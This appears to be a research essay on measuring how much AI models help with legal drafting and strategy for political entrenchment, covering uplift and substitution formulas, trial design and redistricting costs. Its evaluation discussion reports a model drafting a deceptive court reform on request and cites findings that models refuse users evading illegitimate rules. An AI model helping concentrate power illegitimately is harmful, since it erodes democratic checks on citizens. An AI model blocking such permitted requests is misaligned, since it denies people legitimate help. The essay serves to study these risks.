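# Measuring how much AI helps with legal drafting and strategy for political entrenchment

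## Entrenchment through law, and where AI could help

Political entrenchment means changing rules or institutions so that those in power become hard to remove or check. Elected leaders in many countries have done this by passing laws that put new judges on a court, change who may own a newspaper or television station, or redraw electoral districts. Much of the effort is legal work, which includes finding out what other governments have done, writing the text, explaining it in public and defending it when opponents sue. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write and analyse legal text. This raises the questions of whether they make entrenchment easier and how to measure the difference.

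### From coups to statutes

Entrenchment is one part of democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of elections, courts, media or rights by those who hold office. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) shows that the most blatant varieties of backsliding have declined. She counts five executive coups, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution all at once, in the 1990s, beginning with Peru's in 1992, and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Open ballot fraud on election day has also become rarer.

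A slower process, which Bermeo calls "executive aggrandizement", has become more common. Elected executives weaken the checks on their power one by one, through institutional changes that make it harder for the opposition to challenge them. Its defining feature is that each change either goes to some sort of vote or is decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the result of a democratic mandate. An aggrandizer is an office-holder or group that extends its own power by weakening the checks on it.

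Ecuador under President Rafael Correa is one of Bermeo's cases. In 2008, 64 percent of voters approved his new constitution. His government changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats, and it barred banks and their shareholders from owning media outlets. In 2013 his party won 73 percent of the seats in the legislature, and Bermeo acknowledges that programmes that cut poverty helped it win. Two years later the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits.

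Legal scholars have described the legal tools used in the same events. In *Abusive Constitutionalism*, Landau (2013) gave that name to the use of constitutional amendment and replacement to erode the democratic order. He argues that because military coups have fallen out of favour, would-be autocrats make subtle constitutional changes that make them "difficult to dislodge" and that disable or pack the courts. The resulting regimes still hold elections and are not fully authoritarian, but they are significantly less democratic than before.

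*Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) covers ordinary statutes as well as constitutions. Scheppele applies the term to leaders who use "electoral mandates plus constitutional and legal change" to advance an illiberal agenda. She writes that the first sign is a concerted and sustained attack on the institutions meant to check the leader, even when the leader acts in the name of the voters. Her main case is Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68 percent of the seats in 2010 with 53 percent of the vote. A single two-thirds vote could amend the constitution, so Fidesz was able to replace it and pass thousands of pages of new law in one term.

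Scheppele's version is probably the most useful of the three for studying AI, because so much of the drafting is in ordinary statutes. The pattern also seems general. Huq and Ginsburg (2018) found that over 25 years the risk of sudden collapse had fallen while the risk of gradual decay had spiked, and they did not exempt the United States. Still, the method often fails. Correa accepted defeat in his attempt to extend his time in office, and voters elected his successor.

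### The tasks

An aggrandizer with a friendly majority still has a lot of desk work to do, which falls roughly into research on foreign precedents, drafting, legal justification, timing, and defence in court.

Research matters because leaders copy each other. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan filled the Constitutional Court with judges of his own choosing while widening its jurisdiction. Orbán did the same a year later, and according to Scheppele, critics could not tell whether he was packing the court or helping it with an excessive workload. Poland's government later claimed that it had borrowed its judicial reforms from another European Union member state, which it did not name. Leaders can use a foreign precedent both as a design and as an excuse. Language models are well suited to finding and comparing laws across many languages, so this may be where they can help most easily.

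Entrenchment through law can require drafting many laws. Erdoğan's party passed more than five hundred in his first two years in office, and Bermeo notes that many of the laws from his years in power undercut institutions of accountability. Each new law has to fit with existing statutes. A model can draft such laws quickly and look for conflicts with existing ones, but its speed is little evidence of whether a legislature could enact the drafts without heavy repair.

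Someone then has to justify the measure. Petrov (2024) points out in *How to Detect Abusive Constitutional Practices* that this sort of abuse works only if outside observers see it as at least somewhat legitimate. The explanatory memorandum and the minister's speech are therefore part of how the abuse works. Language models write such prose fluently, but they cannot supply the reputation that gives a respected professor's signed opinion most of its weight.

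The case that a model would help is weaker for timing, meaning the order and speed of the steps. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, drew on sixteen cases and concluded that small, incremental abuses divide and disorient oppositions. But majorities in El Salvador, Hungary and Poland used urgency procedures and similar shortcuts to pass constitutional amendments and sweeping reforms in days, according to Rogers's *Parliamentary Rules in Democratic Backsliding and Resilient Design*, a report for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA. A model could help users on either side read parliamentary rulebooks, which Rogers says non-experts find hard to disentangle. But knowing when to move depends on facts that may not be written down anywhere, such as how loyal a coalition partner is.

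Strategic advice may still matter. *Democracy in Trouble*, a study that pairs democracies that survived such leaders with similar ones that did not, found that incumbents in the surviving democracies made critical errors, including major policy blunders. If that is right, advice that prevented errors might be worth more than any amount of drafting, though it would also be much harder to test.

Defending entrenchment measures in court looks like ordinary litigation, and a model could help write the briefs. How much a good brief matters depends on the judges. By Scheppele's account, Hungary's constitutional court took three years to capture. Legal argument can still matter during such a period, but it may matter little afterwards. *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) collects cases in which courts themselves legitimated antidemocratic laws, banned opposition parties or struck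 down presidential term limits.

None of these tasks supplies votes, which limits how much legal help, from a model or anyone else, can achieve. Besides incrementalism, Haggard and Kaufman name polarization and the ruler's control of the legislature as causes of backsliding. Fidesz had its two-thirds majority before the legal work began, and better drafting would not have produced that majority.

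### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A report that an AI model "helped" with an authoritarian request could be an answer to any of these:

1. Will the model help? This is willingness: whether the model agrees to the request.
2. Can it help? This concerns the quality of the work once the model has agreed.
3. Does its help add anything to what the user already has?

Only the last of these is about operational uplift, which is how much better a user does on a real task with the model than without it.

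Whether a model complies, how well it does the work, and how much uplift it provides are separate questions. One model may comply with a request for a survey of foreign court laws but get half of them wrong, while another may be able to write a competent bill but refuse. A third may write the bill for a justice ministry whose own drafters would have finished an equally good one within days, in which case the uplift is zero or a few saved hours.

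AI may add little for the head of a national government with a solid majority, who can already call on ministries, law professors and outside firms. Orbán's new constitution, Correa's referendum and Erdoğan's early laws all came before language models could do legal work of any quality. If AI does add much, it may add more for people with fewer resources, such as a provincial governor or a small party with no constitutional lawyers.

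AI may also help a leader whose own lawyers are unwilling to. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that seizing power has so far required many people to cooperate, and that AI workforces could remove this requirement. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* makes a related point about heads of state, who have always had to rely on a ruling coalition of officials and generals. Both pieces concern far more capable systems and far more extreme outcomes than a law about the courts, and 80,000 Hours concedes that democracies rarely backslide all the way to dictatorship. But a modest version of the argument still applies. A drafter can resign or leak the draft, and a leader who needs fewer drafters runs less of that risk. This is a hypothesis about substitution, the degree to which a user with AI matches a user with hired professionals, and counting model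 refusals cannot confirm it.

### Why legality does not settle legitimacy

Anyone who builds a test for help with entrenchment has to decide which tasks count. Legality cannot be the criterion, because this kind of entrenchment works by staying within the law. Legitimacy is a more useful standard. A change of rules is legitimate when those in power reach it by a fair process, remain answerable to others afterwards, and are open about what it does. AI companies already use the term. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company intends for its model Claude, tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways" (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*).

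Applying that instruction is difficult, because court reform, media mergers and redistricting are also ordinary politics. Petrov gives two pairs of examples about courts. Scholars celebrated Canada and the United Kingdom for a system of judicial review that leaves the last word to the legislature, while a 2023 Israeli plan to let parliament override the Supreme Court caused alarm. Germany's justice ministries largely govern its courts, and few people object, yet critics attacked Poland's government for giving the executive more power over court administration. Ecuador's ban on bank ownership of media outlets would look like a sensible conflict-of-interest rule in many countries. Populations move, so somebody has to redraw district lines, and every new map helps some candidates and hurts others.

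In *Healing Liberal Democracies*, Dixon and Landau (2022) observe that constitutional democracies erode and recover through the same mechanisms, including amending or replacing the constitution and passing new legislation. A model that refused every request about restructuring a court would therefore also refuse to help a government trying to undo its predecessor's damage. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) report that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help users get round rules, even when the authority behind the rules is illegitimate. If models respond more to rule-breaking than to illegitimacy, they may refuse a citizen trying to evade an aggrandizer's law more often than an aggrandizer asking for help writing it. This is an inference from the paper's finding and would need its own test.

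Some scholars look for bad faith. Petrov doubts that this is enough, because outsiders cannot know a ruler's motives, motives within a parliament are mixed, and partisan aims are common in healthy politics. Signs that an observer can check are more practical, and three of them cover most cases.

One tactic is unfair process, such as rushing a judicial reform through an urgency procedure meant for crises, or folding it into a huge bill on other subjects so that legislators must accept or reject the whole bill. Rogers warns that robust democracies use some of these tactics too. They signal backsliding when majorities use them regularly against courts, the media and other safeguards.

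Escape from accountability is the most developed sign because Petrov proposes a three-step test for it. An analyst first asks how likely the measure is to impair an existing check substantially, either by making it less independent or by stopping it from working. The analyst then looks at the surrounding system, including other recent changes, and asks whether adequate checks would remain. Last, the analyst looks for safeguards that soften the harm. The enlarged courts in Turkey and Hungary show why the second step matters. Adding judges to a court with a growing caseload looks harmless in isolation, but much less so when the governing party picks the judges and has weakened other checks.

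Concealment is a gap between what a measure does and what its sponsors say it does. *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall's test of how AI models respond to authoritarian requests, includes an unusually plain example, a request to design a court reform that ends judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary". Real clients would seldom write this down, but an observer can still compare the official explanation with the text of the law.

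No single sign is proof, because governments can have good reasons to draft in private and real emergencies call for speed. Measurement is also complicated because the same legal work can serve different purposes. For example, a comparison of judicial retirement ages in ten countries is the same document whoever orders it. A model's skill at ordinary legal work therefore helps indicate what it could do for an aggrandizer, at least in research and drafting, but it is a much poorer guide to the model's ability to help with timing and political strategy.

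### What the direct evidence covers

The direct evidence covers only whether models are willing to help. In March 2026 Hall put 138 scenarios to five leading models to test how far each one resisted. Some models refused every direct request, and others complied with many; xAI's Grok 4 produced the deceptive court reform. The scenarios extend well beyond law, to surveillance, disinformation and the misuse of company data. AI models scored the responses, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human raters. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, later reported that Anthropic had adopted the test for its model Opus 4.8 under the name "Undermining liberal democracy", which suggests that developers take the question seriously, but the test still measures only willingness. It did not have constitutional lawyers grade the court reform as legal work, and it did not compare people who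 had a model with people who had only their usual staff and search tools. Measuring uplift would require both, on tasks that resemble what an aggrandizer's office does. Studies of ordinary legal work can provide indirect evidence for part of this, but their users were not trying to entrench anyone, and their tasks leave out most of the strategy.

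## How uplift is defined and calculated

"Uplift" has several meanings in AI research. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the word, but has used it for the change from one model version to the next. The word also implies improvement, although AI can make people worse at a task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the concept "not well defined and therefore difficult to operationalize". A claim that a model "gives uplift" to a government therefore means little unless it specifies the user, the task and the comparison.

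### Two formulas

For a stated user and a stated task:

Uplift = (mean result with AI and existing tools) − (mean result with existing tools alone)

The second term is the baseline, which includes whatever staff, advisers, databases and search engines the user already has. The result can be negative, which means the user did worse with the AI than without it.

Substitution compares AI with hired help:

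Substitution = (user with AI − user alone) ÷ (user with professionals − user alone)

"Alone" here means with ordinary tools but without hired professionals. At 0% the AI adds nothing, and at 100% the user does as well with AI as with professionals. The figure can go above 100%. It is not meaningful when professionals barely improve the result, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

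Researchers can use these formulas to measure uplift in the quality of the work, the time it takes, its cost, the chance of success, and the number of people who must be involved. For time, cost and people, lower figures are better, so the subtraction is reversed. Uplift can differ between outcomes. If a ministry produces a bill of the same quality with AI in three days instead of ten, the uplift is zero in quality and seven days in time. The number of people deserves more attention here than in an ordinary productivity study because anyone involved could resign or leak information.

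The chance of success also depends on how many attempts the user gets. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working, there is about a 67% chance that at least one of five independent attempts will work. The extra attempts help only if the user can recognise a good draft.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer to measure uplift on harmful tasks as a ratio rather than a difference. They divide the performance of people with AI by that of people without it, so 1 means no change and 5 means five times as good. A ratio has no units, which makes it easier to compare tasks scored in different ways. When the baseline is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has given someone an entirely new capability.

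The ratio is less useful for users who are already competent, because success rates cannot exceed 100%. A team that succeeds 70% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.43. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, but no user with a baseline success rate above 20% could reach it. The ratio can also be infinite by chance, when nobody in a small control group succeeds. If 5% of people could do a task unaided, a control group of eight (the group size in one Anthropic trial that Vaccaro and colleagues review) would contain no successes about two times in three. Differences can make large relative changes look trivial, since a rise from 1% to 3% is only two percentage points but triples the success rate. Because both measures can mislead, it is sensible to publish the raw success rates with and without AI.

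### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a provincial governor's office with no constitutional lawyer has to draft a bill reorganising the courts. A better-resourced office with professional drafters does the same task, and a panel of experts marks each draft as acceptable or not.

| Invented example | Acceptable without AI | Acceptable with AI | Uplift | Ratio | Needed per arm |
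|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small team | 20% | 45% | 25 points | 2.25 | about 54 |
| Team with professionals | 70% | 74% | 4 points | 1.06 | about 1,980 |

The small team's substitution is (45 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20), or 50%, which means AI gives it half the improvement it would get from hiring professionals. The same model adds only four points for the team that already has professionals.

The last column shows how many people a trial would need in each arm, meaning each of the groups that it compares. It assumes two common conventions. The trial runs a 5% risk of a false alarm when AI has no effect in either direction (a two-sided 5% test), and it has an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the effect is real (80% power). With success rates p₁ and p₂, and p̄ for their average, the number per arm is:

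n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so smaller effects take many more people to detect. The four-point effect needs about 37 times as many people as the 25-point effect.

Few trials are close to that size. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, the median had 110 participants and only three had more than 1,000. A trial with 110 people split into two arms would be just large enough to detect the small team's gain, but its chance of detecting the professionals' gain would be under 8%, barely above the false-alarm rate. A national government resembles the team with professionals, so a trial of realistic size will probably detect no gain for the users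 who matter most, whether or not AI helps them. Savings in time or staff might be easier to detect, if those effects are larger.

Substitution is even harder to estimate because it needs a third arm and combines the errors of all three. With 54 people per arm, the 50% in the example would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 81%. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side would take about 520 people per arm.

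Sources also disagree about how strict the conventions should be. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for novel claims, because early false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% rate but ask for at least 95% power, because they think missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. The two rules require similar sample sizes in the invented example. The first requires about 92 people per arm for the small team and 3,350 for the professionals, and the second about 89 and 3,270.

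Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument on biological weapons, where one missed danger could be catastrophic, but their argument is weaker on entrenchment. Court-curbing laws usually pass in public, and later governments sometimes repeal them. A false alarm, meanwhile, could lead AI companies to block help with legitimate court reform. A trial of legal drafting should probably weigh missed dangers and false alarms more evenly.

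### Running a trial

The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, all concerning biological, chemical, nuclear or computer-security threats and none concerning law or politics. The best available template is the eight-week randomized trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether language models helped 153 people with little laboratory experience perform five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

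Hong and colleagues advertised around Boston and accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They were studying novices, so undergraduates were a reasonable choice. Recruiting for a trial about entrenchment is harder, because lawyers working for a leader who wants to entrench their power won't volunteer. Paskov and colleagues heard that the people of most interest in misuse studies are often impossible to recruit, so researchers use students or professionals whose motives differ from theirs. One expert who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A trial with law students would give a fair estimate of the uplift for a small office with no specialists. It would probably overstate the uplift for a justice ministry, whose lawyers would write better drafts than the students without AI. Former ministry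 lawyers and legislative drafters would be a better match for the ministry, but they would cost much more.

Hong and colleagues compared 77 people who had language models and the internet with 76 who had the internet alone. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to the two arms. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether users contributed anything or merely passed on what the model wrote. To measure substitution, researchers would also need an arm in which users work with professionals. To measure what AI adds for such users, they would need another arm with both professionals and AI. Offices draft laws in teams whose members share what they learn, so researchers should assign whole teams to an arm. The 54 in the example then means 54 teams, which raises the cost of the study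 further.

**Permitted tools.** Everyone in the biology trial worked on laptops supplied by the researchers. In the control arm, firewalls blocked language models, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read online forums but not post, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. These restrictions suited a study of novices working alone. In a study of office-holders, who can telephone a law professor, a control arm without that option would inflate the measured uplift.

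It is less clear whether control groups should be allowed to use AI that is already built into everyday software. Paskov and colleagues report that studies vary widely in what they let control groups use, and one of their experts noted that the effect of AI is always relative to some earlier technology. A study can legitimately let its control group use today's search engines to measure what one more model adds, or exclude AI entirely to measure what AI adds as a whole, but the two results are not interchangeable.

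Some people in a control arm will also cheat. In the biology trial, 4 of the 76 admitted to occasionally using AI tools, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The experts' remedies include restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two arms, and an amnesty at the end for participants who confess.

The model can change during a trial. One expert described an unannounced update after which the same model refused far more requests. In a trial of court-reform drafting, such an update could look like a loss of legal skill. The developer can prevent this by freezing a version for the length of the study. Researchers also have to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so their result reflects what the models could do without those filters. A public product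 might have helped less. A drafting trial with safeguards on should count refusals separately from bad drafts.

Before the random assignment, all 153 participants took a four-hour course on using language models. Such training is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test, and four hours may be too little. An AI company employee told Paskov and colleagues that complete novices would show little uplift but might succeed after six months of practice. The laboratory evidence is mixed. Of the participants with models, 40% never uploaded an image for analysis, which suggests that they missed useful features, but participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. A governor's staff would have months to learn, so a drafting trial should at least measure participants' skill with AI beforehand and balance it between the groups.

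**Blind grading.** In Hong and colleagues' trial, the assessors did not know which samples came from participants with AI. Participants submitted samples under secret ID codes to two couriers who took no part in the grading, and the assessors received samples from both arms mixed together. But participants always know whether they have AI, and confidence or disappointment may affect how hard they work. Paskov and colleagues found no full solution to this.

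Blinding is harder with prose than with cell counts. Researchers can remove names and standardise the formatting, but a grader may still recognise a model's style. Asking graders to guess the arm of each draft would show how often they can. *Principles and Guidelines* also warns that AI can raise scores through fluency or sheer length. A rubric for a bill should therefore reward specific legal achievements, such as spotting a conflict with an existing statute. Grading several stages of the work would help too, as the 2025 laboratory study argues for its own field. (Whether a high grade predicts anything outside the trial is a further problem.)

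Researchers should publish their main outcome measure before the study starts and write the analysis plan before they learn who was in which arm, as Hong and colleagues did. Hong and colleagues also counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures in the main analysis. If frustrated users without AI are more likely to give up, leaving them out would make the control arm look better than it was.

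*Principles and Guidelines* provides a template for the final claim, with blanks for the population, the type of AI access, the effect, the comparison and the period. For the invented example, the claim might read, "Among small offices drafting one court bill over two weeks, access to a named model raised the share of acceptable drafts by 25 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 42) compared with their usual tools." A broad claim such as "AI helps autocrats write laws" leaves out the comparison and the period. The template ends with a statement that anything beyond the claim's scope needs more evidence.

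### Choosing a stand-in for the real task

Even a well-run trial can test the wrong task. Researchers have to narrow many possible strategies to a task that people can attempt in a few days, and Paskov and colleagues quote an expert's warning that finding no uplift on one path does not rule out uplift on others. This is a serious limit for entrenchment, because a trial might show that a model doesn't help people draft a judicial retirement law but fail to measure whether it helps them find an unfamiliar route to the same end.

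Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using safe proxy tasks and checking how well they predict the dangerous ones. They would rate each task numerically on features such as complexity, required expertise and time, then use the ratings to calculate how similar two tasks are. Their example, which uses made-up ratings for two biology tasks, gives a similarity of 0.78 and an 88% probability that the proxy is valid.

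The standard of validity is unclear, though. In the main text, a proxy must explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on related tasks, which means a correlation above 0.5. In the appendix, a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which explains only about 6%. A proxy that met only the weaker standard would be a poor basis for decisions about an AI model. Legal tasks are easier to build safely than weapons tasks because many court-curbing laws are public documents, and researchers can base tasks on them without creating a new danger.

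Several of the experts' other remedies depend on cooperation between institutions: shared libraries of tasks, agreed conventions for control groups, and advisory boards that decide which details are safe to publish. The experts also suggest natural experiments, in which a company introduces a tool to some users before others and researchers compare the two groups. A parliament's drafting office could do this with an AI assistant, which would provide useful evidence about ordinary bills but little about strategy. These remedies are still only proposals, and they come from a small sample of experts that included one person from an AI company.

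### How to read a null result

Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome in advance. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This result does not rule out that the models helped. The interval is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter and with their raising it to more than two and a half times. It is so wide because only nine people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have given a trial with about 75 people per arm a 90% chance of showing a difference. Subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. At the control arm's actual success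 rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to claim no meaningful effect run an equivalence test. The researchers decide in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything that large. Hong and colleagues' result rules out a fivefold increase in the success rate, the size that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a safety concern, but it does not rule out a doubling. Whether the nine successes are reassuring therefore depends on the size of effect that worries the reader.

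The other results lean towards a modest benefit. People with language models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate was about 1.4 times as high with models, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect. At most, it supports the conclusion that mid-2025 models probably helped these novices a little and are unlikely to have helped them enormously.

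A drafting trial should use a pilot study to measure the baseline. If almost none or almost all small offices can write an acceptable bill without the model, a simple pass mark will hide most of the model's effect. Partial scores would capture some of it.

The biology result is weak evidence about law. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it shows manual techniques, such as sterile technique, that are hard to convey in text and have no equivalent in legal drafting. Written planning tasks are a closer comparison, and the review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists ratios between 0.94 and 2.5 for them. But those trials were often small or published without their sample sizes, and the ratio for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on plans for acquiring biological weapons was 2.1 in one report and 1.5 in a later one, a large gap for what sounds like the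 same task.

Results like these also go out of date quickly. The biology trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released during the trial. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had reported on Opus 4.5, and it has since released Claude Sonnet 5.5. On a virus-reconstruction task, the ratios Anthropic reported rose from 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Users also improve with practice.

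A null result probably goes out of date sooner than a positive one, because a later model may help people where an earlier one did not. If a model did help, a stronger successor will usually help too, unless its developer has tightened the safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to save time by predicting uplift for new models from their benchmark scores, with occasional human trials as a check. This method requires a set of past uplift measurements, and none exist for entrenchment.

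### Substitution as a safety threshold

Anthropic already uses a form of substitution to decide how dangerous a model is. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" the lack of which now prevents their development. The test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do, from start to finish, work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

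In the policy's footnotes, a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, a "small number" of specialists might be hundreds, and "otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The bar is lower for known weapons, where a model need only be able to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background.

Anthropic (2026) revised the wording of its threshold for novel weapons in May "to better track the threat model of concern". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, and Anthropic accepts in its own report that its models may give such actors significant uplift without meeting the new standard. The choice between measuring uplift and measuring substitution therefore affects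 which models count as dangerous.

In practice Anthropic applies the threshold by judgement, which does not produce a percentage like the 50% in the invented example. For Claude Opus 4.8 it ran only automated tests and no trials with people. It reasoned that the model was weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which had not crossed the threshold. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, Anthropic used both automated and human-run evaluations for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 and again concluded that the model fell short.

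The standard does not work well for law. It works for novel weapons because money alone may not be enough to hire one of a few hundred specialists, so a model that replaces them removes a real barrier. Most legal expertise can be hired. A model that could do everything a good constitutional drafter does would meet the standard, but it would change very little for a president with a ministry full of drafters. In the example of the governor's office, a model at 50% substitution falls well short of replacing a professional, yet the office's share of acceptable drafts more than doubles. Evaluators using a threshold based on substitution alone would flag the first case and miss the second.

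Legal expertise that is generally for hire may not be available to a particular client. A small country may have only a handful of constitutional specialists, and all of them may refuse the work. In such cases a model could provide expertise the client can't otherwise get, much as it might for a weapons programme. Trials would have to recreate this constraint, for example by giving the control group no access to professionals. How often those seeking to entrench themselves face this constraint is an empirical question.

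Two of Anthropic's choices are worth keeping. Describing the team's money and training specifies the user, which the uplift formula requires. Using 2023 as a fixed point of comparison guards against what one of Paskov and colleagues' experts called a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model looks like a small step because the tools it is compared with also keep improving. The requirement to cover the whole job is less useful, because for a law that includes winning a vote in the legislature, which no drafter can do.

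For most legal work, a better test would measure how much paid professional help the user still needs. Researchers could give every team the same bill to draft and the same budget for professional advice, then compare how many hours of advice the teams with and without AI buy to reach the same grade. If the teams with AI needed two hours of a lawyer's time and the others needed forty, the effect would be large even if the finished bills were equally good.

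## What lawyers, drafters and consultants already provide

The baseline for lawmakers in the United States includes their legislature's drafting staff, interest groups that hand out ready-made bills, private law firms, and consultants who draw district maps. The American evidence is unusually detailed because lawsuits and public-records requests have made contracts, invoices and private files public. Most of it comes from Wisconsin and North Carolina, where Republican majorities redrew the districts in 2011, and it covers maps much better than laws on courts or the media.

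### Drafting offices and borrowed bills

Legislators get their cheapest help from state employees. Pennsylvania and Wisconsin both employ nonpartisan staff who turn a legislator's idea into a bill. The state pays their salaries either way, so one more bill costs the legislator nothing. Wisconsin's legislative agencies have also historically supplied the legal advice and technical work for district maps, according to Pines Bach (2021), a law firm that has represented the state's Democratic governor. In 2013 a Democratic and a Republican senator proposed letting the state's drafting office, the Legislative Reference Bureau, draw the maps for legislators to approve, which they said would cost taxpayers nothing (The Daily Cardinal, *Democratic senators continue push for redistricting reform with rising state legal fees*, 2013).

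These offices leave the content to the politicians. The director of Pennsylvania's office told reporters that his staff frequently copy text from bills written by outside groups, and that the legislator decides whether to use it. In March 2017 an aide to Robin Vos, the speaker of Wisconsin's lower house, sent the drafting staff a campus speech bill by the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, and asked them to draft it "as stated".

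Both examples come from a two-year investigation that USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published in 2019. Reporters used an algorithm to compare nearly a million bills with known model legislation, text that interest groups write for lawmakers to copy. Over eight years, lawmakers introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from such models, and more than 2,100 became law. The algorithm detected only near-identical wording, so it missed bills that rephrased a model's ideas.

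Few of the bills the reporters describe were related to entrenchment. Most served an industry or a cause, and some were uncontroversial, such as tougher penalties for human trafficking. The closest to it were "preemption" bills, which state legislatures use to overrule city councils on matters such as the minimum wage.

The investigation still shows how complete the free help can be. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an industry-supported group, produced a model bill that made it harder for asbestos victims to sue. Lawmakers introduced it in at least 32 states, and 12 enacted it. A lawyer who co-chaired one of ALEC's task forces testified for its asbestos bills in at least 13 states. The backers of another bill, on experimental drugs, paid for focus groups to test its name, and it passed in 41 states. A legislator who adopts a bill like these can get the text, the public justification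 and an expert witness almost immediately and at no charge.

### Private law firms

When legislative leaders expect a fight in court, they hire private lawyers. In January 2011 the Republican leaders of Wisconsin's legislature retained the firm Michael Best & Friedrich to help redraw the state's districts. A federal court later described the firm's work in an opinion reprinted in the appendix to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Gill v. Whitford* (2017). The firm supervised two legislative aides and a consultant from another law firm, who worked in a "map room" at its offices. It also hired Ronald Keith Gaddie, a political scientist at the University of Oklahoma. He built a statistical model that estimated each small area's partisan leaning, so the team could predict how a proposed district would vote.

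Drafting began in April, once census data arrived, and the legislature enacted the map that year. The legislature's technology bureau supplied the data and computers loaded with mapping software. The firm added supervision, legal advice and privacy.

The lawyers also prepared for the public hearings and the lawsuits. The Daily Cardinal's *Wisconsin Republican attorneys' communications released under federal court order* (2012) describes 63 pages of their communications, released under a court order. The lawyers had scripted favourable testimony, and one memo advised taking particular care over population figures in the districts that opponents were most likely to question.

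The firm charged the state more than $400,000 for its redistricting work, according to PR Watch's *WI GOP Lawmakers Sign Secrecy Pledge*. Defending the map cost far more, and by June 2019 the legal bill had reached nearly $3.8 million, a figure WisPolitics' *GOP legislators rack up $1.5M in legal bills in first five months* (2019) calculated from invoices and earlier reporting. About $2.1 million of this went on the first lawsuit, including the opponents' legal fees. It is unclear whether the published totals include the drafting work, but drafting was roughly a tenth of the overall cost either way.

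The invoices give a price list for legal help:

- Private lawyers charged Wisconsin's Republican leaders between $300 and $540 an hour.
- One Chicago firm agreed to take the second map lawsuit through trial for a flat fee of $840,000, plus expenses. The expenses included a $6,719 plane ticket for an expert witness.
- Another firm charged $60,000 to argue for ten minutes before the US Supreme Court, on top of $175,000 for other work, according to the Associated Press' *10 minutes at Supreme Court cost Wisconsin $60K*.

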